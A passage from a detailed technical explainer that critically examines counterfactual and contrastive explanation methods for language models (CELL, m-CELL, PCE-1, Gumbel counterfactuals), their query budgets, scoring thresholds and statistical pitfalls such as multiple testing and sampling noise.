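A preference score can be positive or negative. If SteamSHP gives the original reply 0.3 and the new one 0.7, the score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which fails any positive threshold. Luss and colleagues point out that a user could take the absolute value instead, and then this edit would pass a threshold of 0.4.

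A user who wants to improve a poor answer needs edits that raise preference, while one who wants to know what a good answer depended on needs edits that lower it. The ICX360 documentation describes a search for a reply that people would prefer "much less", whereas Wei and colleagues write "more (or less) preferable". In IBM's own run with Granite, the program accepted a reply that the score rated as better, so users have to check the direction of the change themselves.

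The rubrics for conversations are even easier to misread. A "yes" on the harm rubric means that the reply is *not* harmful, and a "yes" on the informativeness rubric means that it "does not provide an insufficient amount of information". More "yes" answers are better in every case.

### The threshold

ICX360 uses a default threshold of 0.5 whichever score the user selects, but 0.5 is not equally demanding for all of them.

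| Score | Texts it compares | What a threshold of 0.5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Both replies, as answers to the original prompt | Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, if they add up to 1 |
| Contradiction | The two replies | A contradiction probability 0.5 above that of the original reply with itself |
| Entailment | Each reply with the original prompt | A change of 0.5 in the probability of the first relation found |
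| Summary | The two prompts, and the two replies | Reply similarity of 0.58 or lower, if prompt similarity is 0.8 and the weights are those in the paper |

A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet for summaries. In the example about the court, both the reversal and the paraphrase would meet it. The same threshold is stricter for preference, and Luss and colleagues must have used a lower one in their experiments, though they don't report it. With one setting of CELL on Llama 3.1 8B, 95 percent of the searches succeeded and the average preference score was 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the average would have been at least 0.42, even if every failed search had ended with the lowest possible score of −1.

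If the two probabilities add up to 1, an average score of 0.35 means that SteamSHP gave the original reply about a 0.68 probability of being the one people would prefer, and the new reply about 0.32. A user might consider the "less preferable" reply slightly worse, or just different.

A user can choose a threshold by scoring some pairs of replies by hand before running any search, and finding the score at which the differences start to matter. The threshold would then at least reflect the user's own judgement.

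### How searching multiplies errors

An accuracy of 72 percent describes a scorer that compares two replies once, but a search for a contrastive explanation tries many edits and keeps one that scores highly. Suppose the scorer wrongly passes only 2 percent of the edits that make no relevant difference. If the search tries 100 such edits and the errors are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one passes. The search would then stop and present that edit as the explanation. Random variation in replies can also cause this, but the scorer's errors remain even if the explained model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so running the model again would not expose them.

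The pairs also differ from those on which SteamSHP was right 72 percent of the time. SteamSHP was trained on comments written in answer to the same post, but a contrastive reply answers a different question from the original reply. Its documentation includes no measurement of how well it scores such pairs.

Users can test a scorer before relying on it. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, a benchmark for preference models and language model judges, contains 16,038 pairs of replies that people compared on the company's public voting site. The replies come from 20 language models and cover more than 121 languages, whereas Luss and colleagues tested CELL only in English. But the two replies in each of these pairs also answer the same question.

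An easier check is to score the finished explanation with a second model that was not used in the search, since the two are less likely to make the same mistake. In the CELL paper, Luss and colleagues searched for contradictions and then measured preference with SteamSHP. The new replies were less preferable by 0.19 to 0.23 on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 when they searched for lower preference directly. The SteamSHP scores therefore also differed between the replies, but they would probably differ for any reply to a different question, whether or not it contradicted the original.

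## Searching for the edit with a limited number of queries

The definition specifies the smallest edit that moves the score past the threshold, but it gives no method for finding one. Testing each candidate edit requires at least one call to the explained model, and customers of a commercial model pay for their calls. Luss and colleagues propose two search procedures. The first, m-CELL (*m* for "myopic"), is a greedy search for short prompts. The second, CELL, works within a query budget, a fixed limit on the number of calls. In the 2024 version of the paper, the two procedures were named CELL and CELL-budget, respectively.

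### Blanking and infilling

Both searches use the same loop. The program splits the prompt into pieces of *k* consecutive words, blanks out one piece, and passes the text to an *infiller*, a separate language model that writes new words for the blank. The program then sends the edited prompt to the model being explained and scores the reply. If the score is below the threshold, the program tries another edit.

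IBM's *CELL Quick Start*, a short code demonstration, runs this loop on the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" with k = 2. This splits the question's 13 words into seven pieces, six pairs and one single word. The explained model, flan-t5-large, answers "Airline". When the program blanks out "way to", the infiller replaces it with "price to", and the model answers "$1,099".

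Luss and colleagues mention three infillers, all older open language models: BERT, T5 and BART. BERT fills each blank with exactly one word, while T5 and BART can use more or fewer words than the original had. The experiments used T5, and IBM's toolkit uses BART by default.

An infiller picks words that fit the rest of the sentence, which keeps the edited prompt readable. But unlike the editor in MiCE, it isn't given the foil as a target label, so it fills the blank with probable words, whether or not they are likely to change the reply. Sometimes it writes the original words again. The search also can't find an edit that the infiller never proposes. For example, it will fail if the reply would change only when "cheapest" replaces "best", but the infiller always writes "fastest".

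Even with one proposed replacement per piece, a prompt split into 400 pieces has more than 10¹²⁰ possible edits. Larger pieces reduce this number, but then every edit rewrites at least *k* words.

### The greedy search

m-CELL first gets the reply to the original prompt. It then replaces each of the *n* pieces separately, leaving the others as they were, and queries the model with each of the *n* edited prompts. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the search is over. Otherwise m-CELL keeps the highest-scoring edit and repeats the procedure on the remaining n − 1 pieces, until an edit passes or there are no pieces left.

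If no edit ever passes, or only the very last one does, the number of calls is

1 + n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = 1 + n(n + 1)/2

This is 37 for 8 pieces and 80,201 for 400. Doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples the cost.

The 2024 paper gives a worst case of *n*! calls, or 40,320 for 8 pieces. Its pseudocode doesn't support this figure, because m-CELL never goes back to try the pieces in a different order. The pseudocode does query the current prompt again at the start of each round, which would raise the total for 8 pieces from 37 to 44, but the program could reuse the reply it already has.

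IBM's released version can stop earlier. One setting is the minimum change in the score between rounds (0.001 by default), and another is apparently the number of rounds allowed without such a change (three by default).

On the New York question, m-CELL needed only one round. It tested all seven pieces before choosing "price to". The program reported seven calls, one for each piece, so its count evidently leaves out the call for the original reply.

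In later rounds, the printed pseudocode compares each new reply with the reply to the current edited prompt, although the definition requires a comparison with the original reply. Suppose the chatbot's original advice is "Wait until next year", and the best edit in the first round changes this to "It depends on the salary". The two don't contradict each other, so the search continues. In the second round, an edit produces "The salary doesn't matter". This contradicts the first-round reply, so the search stops and shows the user the new reply next to "Wait until next year", even though those two are compatible.

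The search can also miss a real change this way. Two rounds might each make the reply worse by 0.3, leaving it well below the original, but neither round alone would pass a threshold of 0.5.

According to the documentation of IBM's program, the preference score measures how people would rate the new reply as a response to the input text, meaning the original prompt. If the program works this way, it follows the definition in every round and the pseudocode is misprinted. IBM's two published m-CELL runs can't confirm this, because both end in the first round, when the current prompt is still the original one. CELL's pseudocode doesn't have this problem, because it always uses the original prompt and reply.

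### The budgeted search

A single round of m-CELL on a prompt with 400 pieces takes 400 calls. CELL instead tests a random selection of edits and makes further changes to the ones that score well. Luss and colleagues adapted this idea from *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024). *Trust Regions* samples continuous inputs, under a limit on queries, to find the region around an input in which an explanation holds. A prompt can't be shifted by 0.1 as a number can, so CELL moves away from a prompt by replacing one more piece.

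Each round begins with a set of *seeds*, which the paper calls centers. To make a seed, the program replaces one piece of either the original prompt or an edited prompt from earlier in the search. It uses the original to explore new combinations and earlier edits to build on previous changes. The parameter α sets the share of seeds that come from earlier edits, and its default in IBM's toolkit is one half. According to the pseudocode, the program picks these earlier edits at random, regardless of their scores.

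The scores matter in the next step. The program makes several samples around each seed, replacing one more piece in each sample, and queries the model with them. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts, half as many as there were seeds, and uses them as the seeds of the next stage, with more samples around each. With a budget of B calls, the program first computes

q = ⌊B / log B⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If the round began with *c* seeds and the current stage has *m*, the number of samples around each seed is

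⌊q / (m × ⌈log c⌉)⌋

where ⌈log c⌉ is log c rounded up.

With a budget of 100 and natural logarithms, log B is 4.61 and q is 21. The first round has four seeds, all made from the original prompt because there are no earlier edits. Log 4 rounds up to 2, so each seed gets ⌊21/8⌋ = 2 samples, for 8 calls. The program keeps the best two prompts, and each gets ⌊21/4⌋ = 5 samples, which takes another 10 calls. If nothing passes the threshold, the round uses 18 calls.

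The second round has eight seeds, and log 8 rounds up to 3. The number of samples per seed is 21/24, which rounds down to zero, so taken literally, the program would rank the results of no queries. The 2024 pseudocode avoids this by scoring the seeds along with the samples. But scoring the seeds too means the first round would take at least four more calls than the 18 above.

IBM's published runs suggest that the released program follows a different rule:

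- With a budget of 50, the formula gives four seeds with one sample each and then two seeds with three samples each, for a total of 10 calls. Two runs with this budget both report exactly 10, so the program can't have spent extra calls on scoring the seeds.
- With a budget of 20, the formula gives zero samples in the first stage and one for each of two seeds in the second, for a total of 2 calls. IBM's run with Granite reports 6.

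The total of six is correct if the program always takes at least one sample per seed, since 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6. With that minimum, the second round at a budget of 100 would take 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 calls, the same as the first. On a long prompt, a search that kept failing would use 18 calls in the third round, 28 in the fourth, and the remaining 18 in the fifth. By then the program has so many seeds that most get only one sample, so it barely samples more densely around the promising ones.

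The toolkit also has a radius setting, which the pseudocode lacks. It restricts new changes to pieces near one that the program has already changed, by default within five positions. This probably helps when the relevant words form a phrase, but it makes it harder to find an edit that requires changes at both the beginning and the end of a long prompt.

### Results on short prompts

Luss and colleagues tested both searches on 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus. They knew of no earlier method for the same task, so they compared the two searches with each other and with a baseline in which they prompted the explained model itself for a contrast.

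In the 2025 version, with Llama 3.1 8B and two-word pieces, CELL found an edit that lowered preference for 95 percent of the prompts, compared with 90 percent for m-CELL. Both methods found contradictions less often, CELL for 71 percent of the prompts and m-CELL for 59 percent. Users would have received no explanation for the rest. With 500 prompts, the differences between the two methods are unlikely to be due to chance. CELL's edits were slightly longer.

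The 2024 version also reports the number of calls. The results for Llama 2 13B with the preference score were as follows:

| Words per piece | Calls, m-CELL | Calls, CELL | Flip rate, m-CELL | Flip rate, CELL | Edit distance, m-CELL | Edit distance, CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 13.5 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

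CELL needed about half as many calls as m-CELL when the prompt was split into one-word pieces, but more calls than m-CELL when the pieces were three words long. This is because m-CELL always finishes a round before it stops, and a round for a twelve-word prompt takes 12 calls with one-word pieces but only 4 with three-word pieces. The size of CELL's rounds depends mainly on the budget, so its average number of calls hardly changed. For a short question, the budget therefore saves calls only if the user wants to edit single words.

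Making fewer calls did not always reduce the running time. With one-word pieces, CELL took 74 seconds on average and m-CELL took 131. The paper states that m-CELL was faster with three-word pieces because it made fewer calls, but it was faster only on the larger model, Llama 2 70B, where it took 54 seconds and CELL took 73. On the 13B model, m-CELL took 72 seconds and CELL took 66.

CELL's higher flip rates may come from trying more edits rather than from its more elaborate strategy. The 2024 paper compares CELL with m-CELL twelve times, using two models, two scores and three sizes of piece. In eleven of these comparisons, the search that made more calls on average also had the higher flip rate, and in the twelfth the flip rates were equal. For contradictions on the 13B model with one-word pieces, for example, m-CELL had a flip rate of 74 percent with 38.9 calls, compared with 67 percent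 and 28.1 calls for CELL. With three-word pieces, CELL had the higher rate, at 80 percent with 18.4 calls, compared with 70 percent and 13.7 calls for m-CELL. Failed searches tend to run longest, so if the number of calls had no effect on success, one would expect the search that made more calls to have the lower flip rate.

A fairer test would give both searches the same number of calls and add a third that picks pieces at random. The 2024 paper has no random search, so it doesn't show how much the seeds and the repeated halving contribute. Some of any gain in flip rate could also come from false explanations, since the scorer has more chances to make a mistake when there are more attempts.

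Luss and colleagues consider their edit distances comparable to those of earlier methods for classifiers. They think their flip rates are lower because language models are harder to explain and because many of the earlier methods could use gradients to choose which words to change. On a twelve-word question, an edit distance of 0.12 is between one and two words, and 0.28 is between three and four.

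They also measured how much of the prompt's content survived by comparing BERT's numerical representations of the original and edited prompts. The similarity was at least 0.99 out of 1 for every model and score. For contradictions, however, the edit distance was as high as 0.34, meaning the search had changed about a third of the words. A measure that still gives 0.99 after such large edits is probably too coarse to detect a change of topic.

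### Long documents

The budget matters when the prompt contains a document. Luss and colleagues applied CELL to 250 news articles, using BART to write the summaries. The average number of calls rose with article length but levelled off for long articles.

That helps keep the user's costs down, but it doesn't show that long articles are as easy to explain as short ones. A search has to stop when it reaches its query limit, even if it hasn't found an edit, so the average number of queries would level off even if searches failed more often on longer articles.

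Smaller pieces generally required more calls because there were more of them to choose from, but this was not always true for longer articles. Luss and colleagues suggest that replacing many consecutive words at once may change the context too much to produce a usable contrast.

They also acknowledge that a search with a limited number of queries may never change the words that determine the answer. When a model answers a question about a document, the answer often comes from one short phrase. Suppose that phrase is in one of 400 pieces, and the search replaces 100 different pieces at random. The chance that it changes the phrase is 25 percent. Following up on high-scoring edits doesn't help much here, because changes elsewhere in the document have little effect on the answer, so their scores don't indicate where to search next.

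Split into ten-word pieces, the same document has only 40, and a budget of 100 queries could cover them all. But the explanation would replace ten words when perhaps only one mattered. CELL could presumably avoid this tradeoff by starting with large pieces and moving to smaller ones, as MExGen does. More simply, IBM's toolkit lets users select which parts of the prompt may change. Someone who wants to know how an answer depends on the wording of the question can keep the document fixed and search for edits only in the question.

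### Why the edit may not be the smallest

Both searches start from the original prompt and replace one piece at a time, so the edits are usually small. Neither search computes the distance between the original and edited prompts unless the score includes it, as the score for summaries does. If several edits pass in the same round, m-CELL returns the one with the highest score, even if it is longer than the others.

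m-CELL does come close to a guarantee in its first round. It tests every piece, so if one of the infiller's proposals is enough on its own, m-CELL will find an edit that changes a single piece. After that, it can go wrong by committing itself too early. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and replacing piece A scores 0.3, while replacing B or C scores 0.2. B and C together score 0.6, but A together with either of them scores only 0.4. m-CELL keeps A, because it had the highest score in the first round, then adds B or C, and passes the threshold only when it has replaced all three. It never tests B and C without A. If two parts of the prompt are each sufficient to produce the original reply, no single change has any effect, and the first choice is little better than a guess.

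CELL doesn't test every piece, so it can miss an edit that changes only one piece. Every sample also keeps the changes in its seed, and no later step removes them. On the New York question, CELL and m-CELL both replaced "way to" with "price to" and got the reply "$1,099". But CELL also listed a second modification, which replaced "to Los" with "to Los", because the infiller had restored the original words. All three of IBM's published CELL runs list two modifications, while both m-CELL runs list one.

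Unnecessary changes are hard to spot unless the replacement is identical to the original. Luss and colleagues also used CELL, with three-word pieces and a budget of 100, on a chatbot they had trained on a company's conduct guidelines. An employee asks whether they may consult for a competitor if senior management and the company's counsel approve, and the chatbot says no. In the edited question, the other company is described only as "not part of" the employer, and the chatbot says yes. They attribute the different answer to whether the client is a competitor, which is plausible. But CELL had also changed the approvers from senior management and counsel to the general counsel alone, which might be why the chatbot said yes.

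A failed search is equally inconclusive, because a different infiller, a larger budget or another random selection might have found an edit that passed.

Finding the smallest possible edit would still take far too many calls, but removing unnecessary changes from a finished explanation takes few. The program could undo the changes, separately and in combination, and keep the smallest set of changes that still passes. In the example with pieces A, B and C, this would find the shorter edit that m-CELL missed. For the consulting question, which has three changes, it would take at most six more calls.

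## Explaining replies that vary from run to run

CELL and m-CELL evaluate each edited prompt using a single reply. When the model samples its replies, the search can therefore return a useless edit as the explanation.

A search that checks only one reply per edit can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model continues a news headline with a right-leaning story 80 percent of the time, and an edit lowers this to 30 percent. A search that started from a right-leaning story would still discard the edit in 30 percent of runs. If one in ten of the edits has an effect of this size and the rest have none, 72 percent of the edits that appear to work after one reply have no effect.

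Goethals and colleagues demonstrate the problem using GPT-2, an early language model. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and measured the sentiment of each story. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive, so it would be wrong to say that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. However, the average sentiment was below zero with the word and above zero without it.

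### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues base their definition on claims of this second sort. They sample many replies to a prompt, run a classifier on each reply, and combine the results into one number:

A(S) = aggregate of C(y₁), C(y₂), …, C(y_N)

Here S is the prompt, y₁ to y_N are the sampled replies, and C is the classifier, which might detect toxic language. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* (PCE) is a set E of parts of the prompt such that A(S) is above a threshold, masking E brings A below the threshold, and masking any smaller selection from E does not. (The directions are reversed for a score like sentiment, where low values are unwanted.) The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents, and masking means replacing them with underscores.

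The third condition makes a PCE irreducible, and one prompt can have several PCEs.

The method classifies each reply on its own, whereas CELL's scoring functions mostly compare a new reply with the original one. The foil is therefore the absence of a property, such as "not right-leaning". This makes it easy to combine many replies, but it limits the method to properties that have a good classifier, which Goethals and colleagues assume is available.

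### Averages, proportions and rare events

The user has to choose how to combine the classifier's results, and different choices can lead to different explanations. Suppose ten stories from one prompt each have a sentiment of +0.1, on a scale from −1 to +1, and a second prompt produces nine stories at +0.5 and one at −0.9. The second prompt has the higher average, 0.36, but it also produces a very negative story. A company that wants its stories to be cheerful overall would prefer the second prompt, and a publisher of bedtime stories might prefer the first.

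The "horrible" example has the same ambiguity. Without that word, the stories are positive on average, but GPT-2 still writes a good number of negative ones. If someone had asked what made GPT-2 likely to write very negative stories, they would have received a different explanation, or none.

An average is of little use for toxic replies, because a chatbot that insults one customer in thirty is unacceptable even if it is polite to the others. It is more useful to ask which words to remove so that the model almost never produces a toxic reply, but answering this takes many more samples. If none of 10 replies is toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). If none of 100 is toxic, that limit falls to 3 percent.

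### The PCE-1 algorithm

Goethals and colleagues present a simple search, PCE-1, as a proof of concept. It works as follows:

1. Sample replies to the original prompt and compute the score. If it doesn't exceed the threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask each part of the prompt separately, sample new replies, and compute a score for each masked prompt.
3. Return every part whose masking alone brings the score below the threshold, starting with the lowest score.
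4. Combine the remaining parts into pairs, then into larger sets, and test these in order of size. Within each size, start with the parts that had the lowest scores in step 2. When a set works, return it and skip all larger sets that contain it.

The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. It tests smaller sets before larger ones, so each explanation is irreducible, at least according to the measured scores.

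Sampling ten replies per prompt requires many model calls. The first two steps take 110 calls for a ten-word headline, and testing all 45 pairs of words would take another 450. CELL needed about 13 calls for a question of similar length.

### Political leaning

In the largest of three case studies, two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's much smaller OLMo 2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines. The classifier PoliticalBiasBERT labeled each story left, center or right. Goethals and colleagues picked headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They then searched for words whose masking reduced the number of right-leaning stories to at most five out of ten.

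For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning stories in eight runs out of ten. Llama wrote three when "RFK" was masked. OLMo wrote none when "Trump" was masked and only one when "to" was masked.

PCE-1 found an average of 3.1 explanations per headline for Llama and 4.8 for OLMo, nearly all of them single words. Some were words one might suspect of leading to a partisan story, but many were not.

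Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the words mattered in other headlines. They ranked words by how often each appeared in an explanation relative to how often it appeared in the headlines, and took the top 20. From 21,382 headlines they had not analysed, they selected the 100 richest in these words and another 100 at random. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8 percent of the time for the first 100 and 38.3 percent for the random 100 (p = 0.008).

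They report a "standard deviation" of about 3 percentage points for each group. This fits the p-value only if it is really the standard error of the average, in which case the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11.5-point difference is about 3 to 20 points. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference could also come from the topics rather than the words, since headlines that mention Netanyahu are mostly about the same few subjects.

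To keep the topics fixed, Goethals and colleagues replaced the 20 words in the selected headlines with synonyms from ChatGPT, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8 to 31.4 percent, below even the rate for random headlines. This is the best evidence in the paper that wording matters apart from topic. But they didn't replace other words with synonyms as a control, so the rate might have fallen after any such rewriting.

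### Sentiment and toxicity

The sentiment study did include a control of this kind. Its prompts were long story openings, and PCE-1 masked whole sentences. One prompt was a sarcastic argument about the right to own dogs, and Llama's continuations had an average negative sentiment of 0.96 out of 1. The average fell to zero when PCE-1 masked two sentences that call it immoral to infringe on dog ownership or use coercion against someone's dog.

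Goethals and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the sentences that the explanations identified, and compared this with paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories was 0.39 with the original prompts, 0.28 after the targeted paraphrases and 0.31 after the random ones. Paraphrasing random sentences therefore achieved most of the improvement. Chatbots tend to write in a positive tone, as the paper notes, so the paraphrases may have been more cheerful than the original sentences.

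The random choice also picked a sentence from the explanation in 31.6 percent of cases, which would make the targeted paraphrases look less effective than they were. But the paper reports no significance test, and the difference of 0.03 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.37. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,200 prompts in each group if the groups were independent, but fewer if both versions start from the same prompts.

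For toxicity, the team ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each on both models. Most prompts never led to a toxic reply. For the worst prompts, PCE-1 searched for words whose masking reduced toxic replies to 5 or fewer in 100. Llama's worst prompt, an unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-", led to toxic text in 27 runs, and masking "merry" reduced this to zero. New prompts built around words from the explanations led to toxic replies from OLMo 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for words drawn from the worst prompts in general. Given 100 samples per group and the paper's standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is about 2 percentage points, so the difference is not evidence that the explanations helped.

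### False explanations from sampling noise

Ten samples per prompt are much better than one, but PCE-1 also runs many tests. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60 percent of the time and no single word has any influence. Each masked headline then still has a rate of 60 percent, but in any ten runs the count may happen to be low. The probability that it is below five is

Σ (k = 0 to 4) (10 choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.17

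With ten words, and therefore ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false explanation is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent.

The published pseudocode requires a score strictly below the threshold, but the paper's results also list masks that scored exactly 5 out of 10. Under this looser rule, false explanations are more common:

| True rate of right-leaning stories | At least one false explanation in ten tests, counting scores below 5 | Counting scores of 5 or below |
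|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 99% |
| 70% | 38% | 80% |
| 80% | 6% | 28% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2% |

The risk that noise alone produces an explanation depends mostly on how far the true rate is from the threshold. This would rarely happen for the many Llama headlines that scored 9 or 10 out of 10. The risk is higher for OLMo, whose scores were often 6 or 7.

Llama also had some borderline cases, such as the headline "Meta Could Face EU Fines Over Alleged Election Disinformation On Facebook And Instagram", which scored 6 out of 10. PCE-1 returned five explanations for it: "Instagram" (0 out of 10 when masked), "Over" (3), "Face" (4), "Election" (4) and "EU" (5). If the true rate is 60 percent and none of the 13 words matters, one would expect about five masks to score 5 or lower by chance. So the last four words may well be noise. "Instagram" is different, because ten runs in a row without a right-leaning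 story would happen only once in about 10,000 tries. (It is also the last word, so the model may be reacting to a blank right where it has to continue.)

The toxicity study used 100 samples, but its threshold was close to some prompts' rates. If a prompt's true rate is 6 percent, a mask with no effect has a 44 percent chance of scoring 5 percent or lower.

The scores in an explanation are also biased downwards. PCE-1 returns the lowest scores first, and these can be low partly by luck. It also only analyses prompts that scored above the threshold, and some of these scored high by luck. A headline with a true rate of 50 percent scores at least 6 out of 10 in 38 percent of attempts. The user will then see a large drop between two prompts that behave the same.

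### Fresh samples and stricter tests

The easiest remedy is to run the original prompt and the explanation again and ignore the replies from the search. Fresh samples don't have the selection bias, because nobody chose them for being low. In the example with a true rate of 60 percent, a useless mask has less than a 2 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent in 100 new runs. Confirming one explanation this way takes 200 calls, including 100 for the original prompt. Running every prompt in the search 100 times would take 1,100 calls for a ten-word headline before testing any pairs.

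One can also require stronger evidence from each test in the search. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false explanation below 5 percent over ten words, each word needs a p-value below 0.005.

The headline about RFK Jr. has ten words, so testing each word requires a correction for ten tests. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide the right-leaning stories between two groups this unevenly. For a fall from 8 to 3 out of 10, as with Llama and "RFK", the one-sided p-value is 0.035, which would pass if it were the only test but fails after the correction. For falls from 8 to 1 or 0, the p-values are 0.003 and 0.0004, so all five of OLMo's explanations pass. If the search also tests pairs of words, the correction has to cover those too.

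Correcting for multiple tests makes it easier to miss real effects, unless the user draws more samples. It therefore makes sense to search with few samples and a loose threshold, then confirm the best candidates with many more. The second stage involves few tests, so the correction has little effect there.

### Comparing whole sets of replies

PCEs need a classifier for the property of interest. In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) proposed a test for whether an edit changed the meaning of the replies in any way. Like a PCE, the test requires only text from the model being tested.

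The test starts with *k* replies to the original prompt and *k* to the edited one. It uses an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to compute two sets of similarities. The first set compares the original replies with each other, and the second compares each original reply with each reply to the edited prompt. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should look alike, because a new reply resembles an original reply as much as the original replies resemble each other. The difference between the two sets is the effect size, ω.

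To find out whether ω is larger than chance would explain, one mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two groups, and computes ω again. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

Shuffling needs no new calls to the model. With a Bonferroni correction for ten edits, the number of shuffles, B, must be at least 200, because otherwise the p-value can't fall below 0.005.

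The 2024 version shuffled the similarities instead of the replies. With ten replies to each prompt, there are 145 similarities but only 20 replies, and one odd reply affects many similarities. Treating the similarities as independent evidence can make the result look more certain than it is. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the same team shuffles the replies and explains that the similarities can't be shuffled freely because they are correlated.

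They tested this version by adding "Act as a doctor" and similar instructions to a medical question. With GPT-4 and OpenAI's embedding model, none of the four medical roles changed the replies significantly, but two of the four other roles did, the comedian and the reviewer for an academic conference. With each of three other embedding models, all four medical roles were significant. The results also depended on ω, the measure of the difference between the collections. With one measure, two of the eight roles were significant, and with another, all eight were. The order of the roles was more stable, with the child and the comedian usually near the top.

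Even if this test were reliable, users couldn't tell from a significant result whether the advice had reversed or only become more formal, because the foil is "any other meaning". The test therefore works best as a check on an edit that another method found. For a yes-or-no property like political leaning, comparing two proportions is simpler and more informative.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) turns the idea into an attribution method. It replaces each token with several similar ones, tests each replacement, and averages the effect sizes and p-values to color the prompt by importance. An average of p-values isn't a valid p-value, though doubling it gives a valid one. The team describes the method as a tool for exploration.

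Tests can also give wrong results when they combine replies to many rewordings of a prompt. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) examined this with ten models and a question about sneakers and boots. A sign test, which counts how often one version beats the other, too often found differences where none existed, and the problem grew with the number of rewordings. The error rate of a permutation test stayed close to the intended level.

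### Edits that should change nothing

Ruling out chance shows that the edit changed the replies, but almost any edit might have done the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 medical questions about 919 patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9 percent of cases, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it in 14.1 percent, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

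Their remedy is to compare the edit of interest with harmless ones. For each edited prompt, they have a language model paraphrase the original while changing a similar share of its tokens, then test whether the edit of interest has a larger effect than the paraphrase. They applied this to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level. The method can still find real effects, as it detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

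This kind of comparison would be useful for PCEs. Masking any one of at least five words in the headline, including "to", stopped OLMo's story about RFK Jr. from leaning right. The statistics rule out sampling noise, but it's hard to believe that "to" makes a headline right-leaning. OLMo may write a different kind of story when a headline has a gap. One could check this by paraphrasing the headline without leaving a gap, or by comparing the effect of masking each word with the effect of masking words that shouldn't matter.

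### Holding the noise fixed

Instead of averaging over the randomness, one can keep it the same in both runs. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a known method for sampling, the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *i*, the software draws a random number u(i) between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of

z(i)/T − ln(−ln u(i))

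where z(i) is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. This gives every token exactly the probability it has under ordinary sampling, but separates what the model contributes, z, from the luck of the draw, u. One can then change the prompt, keep all the values of u, and see what the model would have written with the same luck. If the edit leaves the scores unchanged, the reply is identical.

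Suppose the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 75 percent, and an edit lowers this to 62 percent. If the answers before and after the edit are sampled with independent random draws, they differ in 44 percent of cases, mostly by chance. If both are sampled with the same draws, they differ in 13 percent of cases, always changing from "Yes" to "No" and always because of the edit.

This comes close to Lipton's comparison of Smith with himself in a nearby possible world. Ravfogel and colleagues stress the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between an *intervention* and a *counterfactual*. An intervention shows what replies the edited prompt tends to produce, while a counterfactual shows what one particular reply would have been with that edit. Despite its name, a PCE shows the effect of an intervention, but a user who asks why the chatbot advised against the job on Tuesday afternoon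 is asking about the counterfactual.

When nobody recorded the random numbers behind a reply, Ravfogel and colleagues infer them with "hindsight" sampling, which draws values of u that would have produced exactly the observed text. Many sets of values would produce that text, so one reply can have several counterfactuals. The counterfactuals also depend on the sampling method, because two methods can give tokens the same probabilities but produce different replies after the edit.

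The main obstacle for ordinary users is that they receive only text. Inferring the noise requires the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, and replaying it requires control over how the software picks each token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from student writing by using a language model as a stand-in for the student. An open model could stand in for a closed chatbot in the same way, but the counterfactual reply would then come from the open model, and the closed chatbot might have produced a different one.

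*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, lists two alternatives to controlling the noise: making the model deterministic, or averaging over many replies. It uses deterministic generation because, with random sampling, even a small change to a prompt often leads to a completely different story. Customers who cannot change the temperature have to average instead.

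## Edits found by search compared with edits the model proposes

CELL may send dozens of edited prompts before one of them passes the threshold. A user could instead ask a language model for an edit that would reverse the reply, then send that edit once to see whether it works. Luss and colleagues compared CELL with this shortcut, which usually failed, but the comparison favored CELL in several ways.

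### The baseline in the CELL experiments

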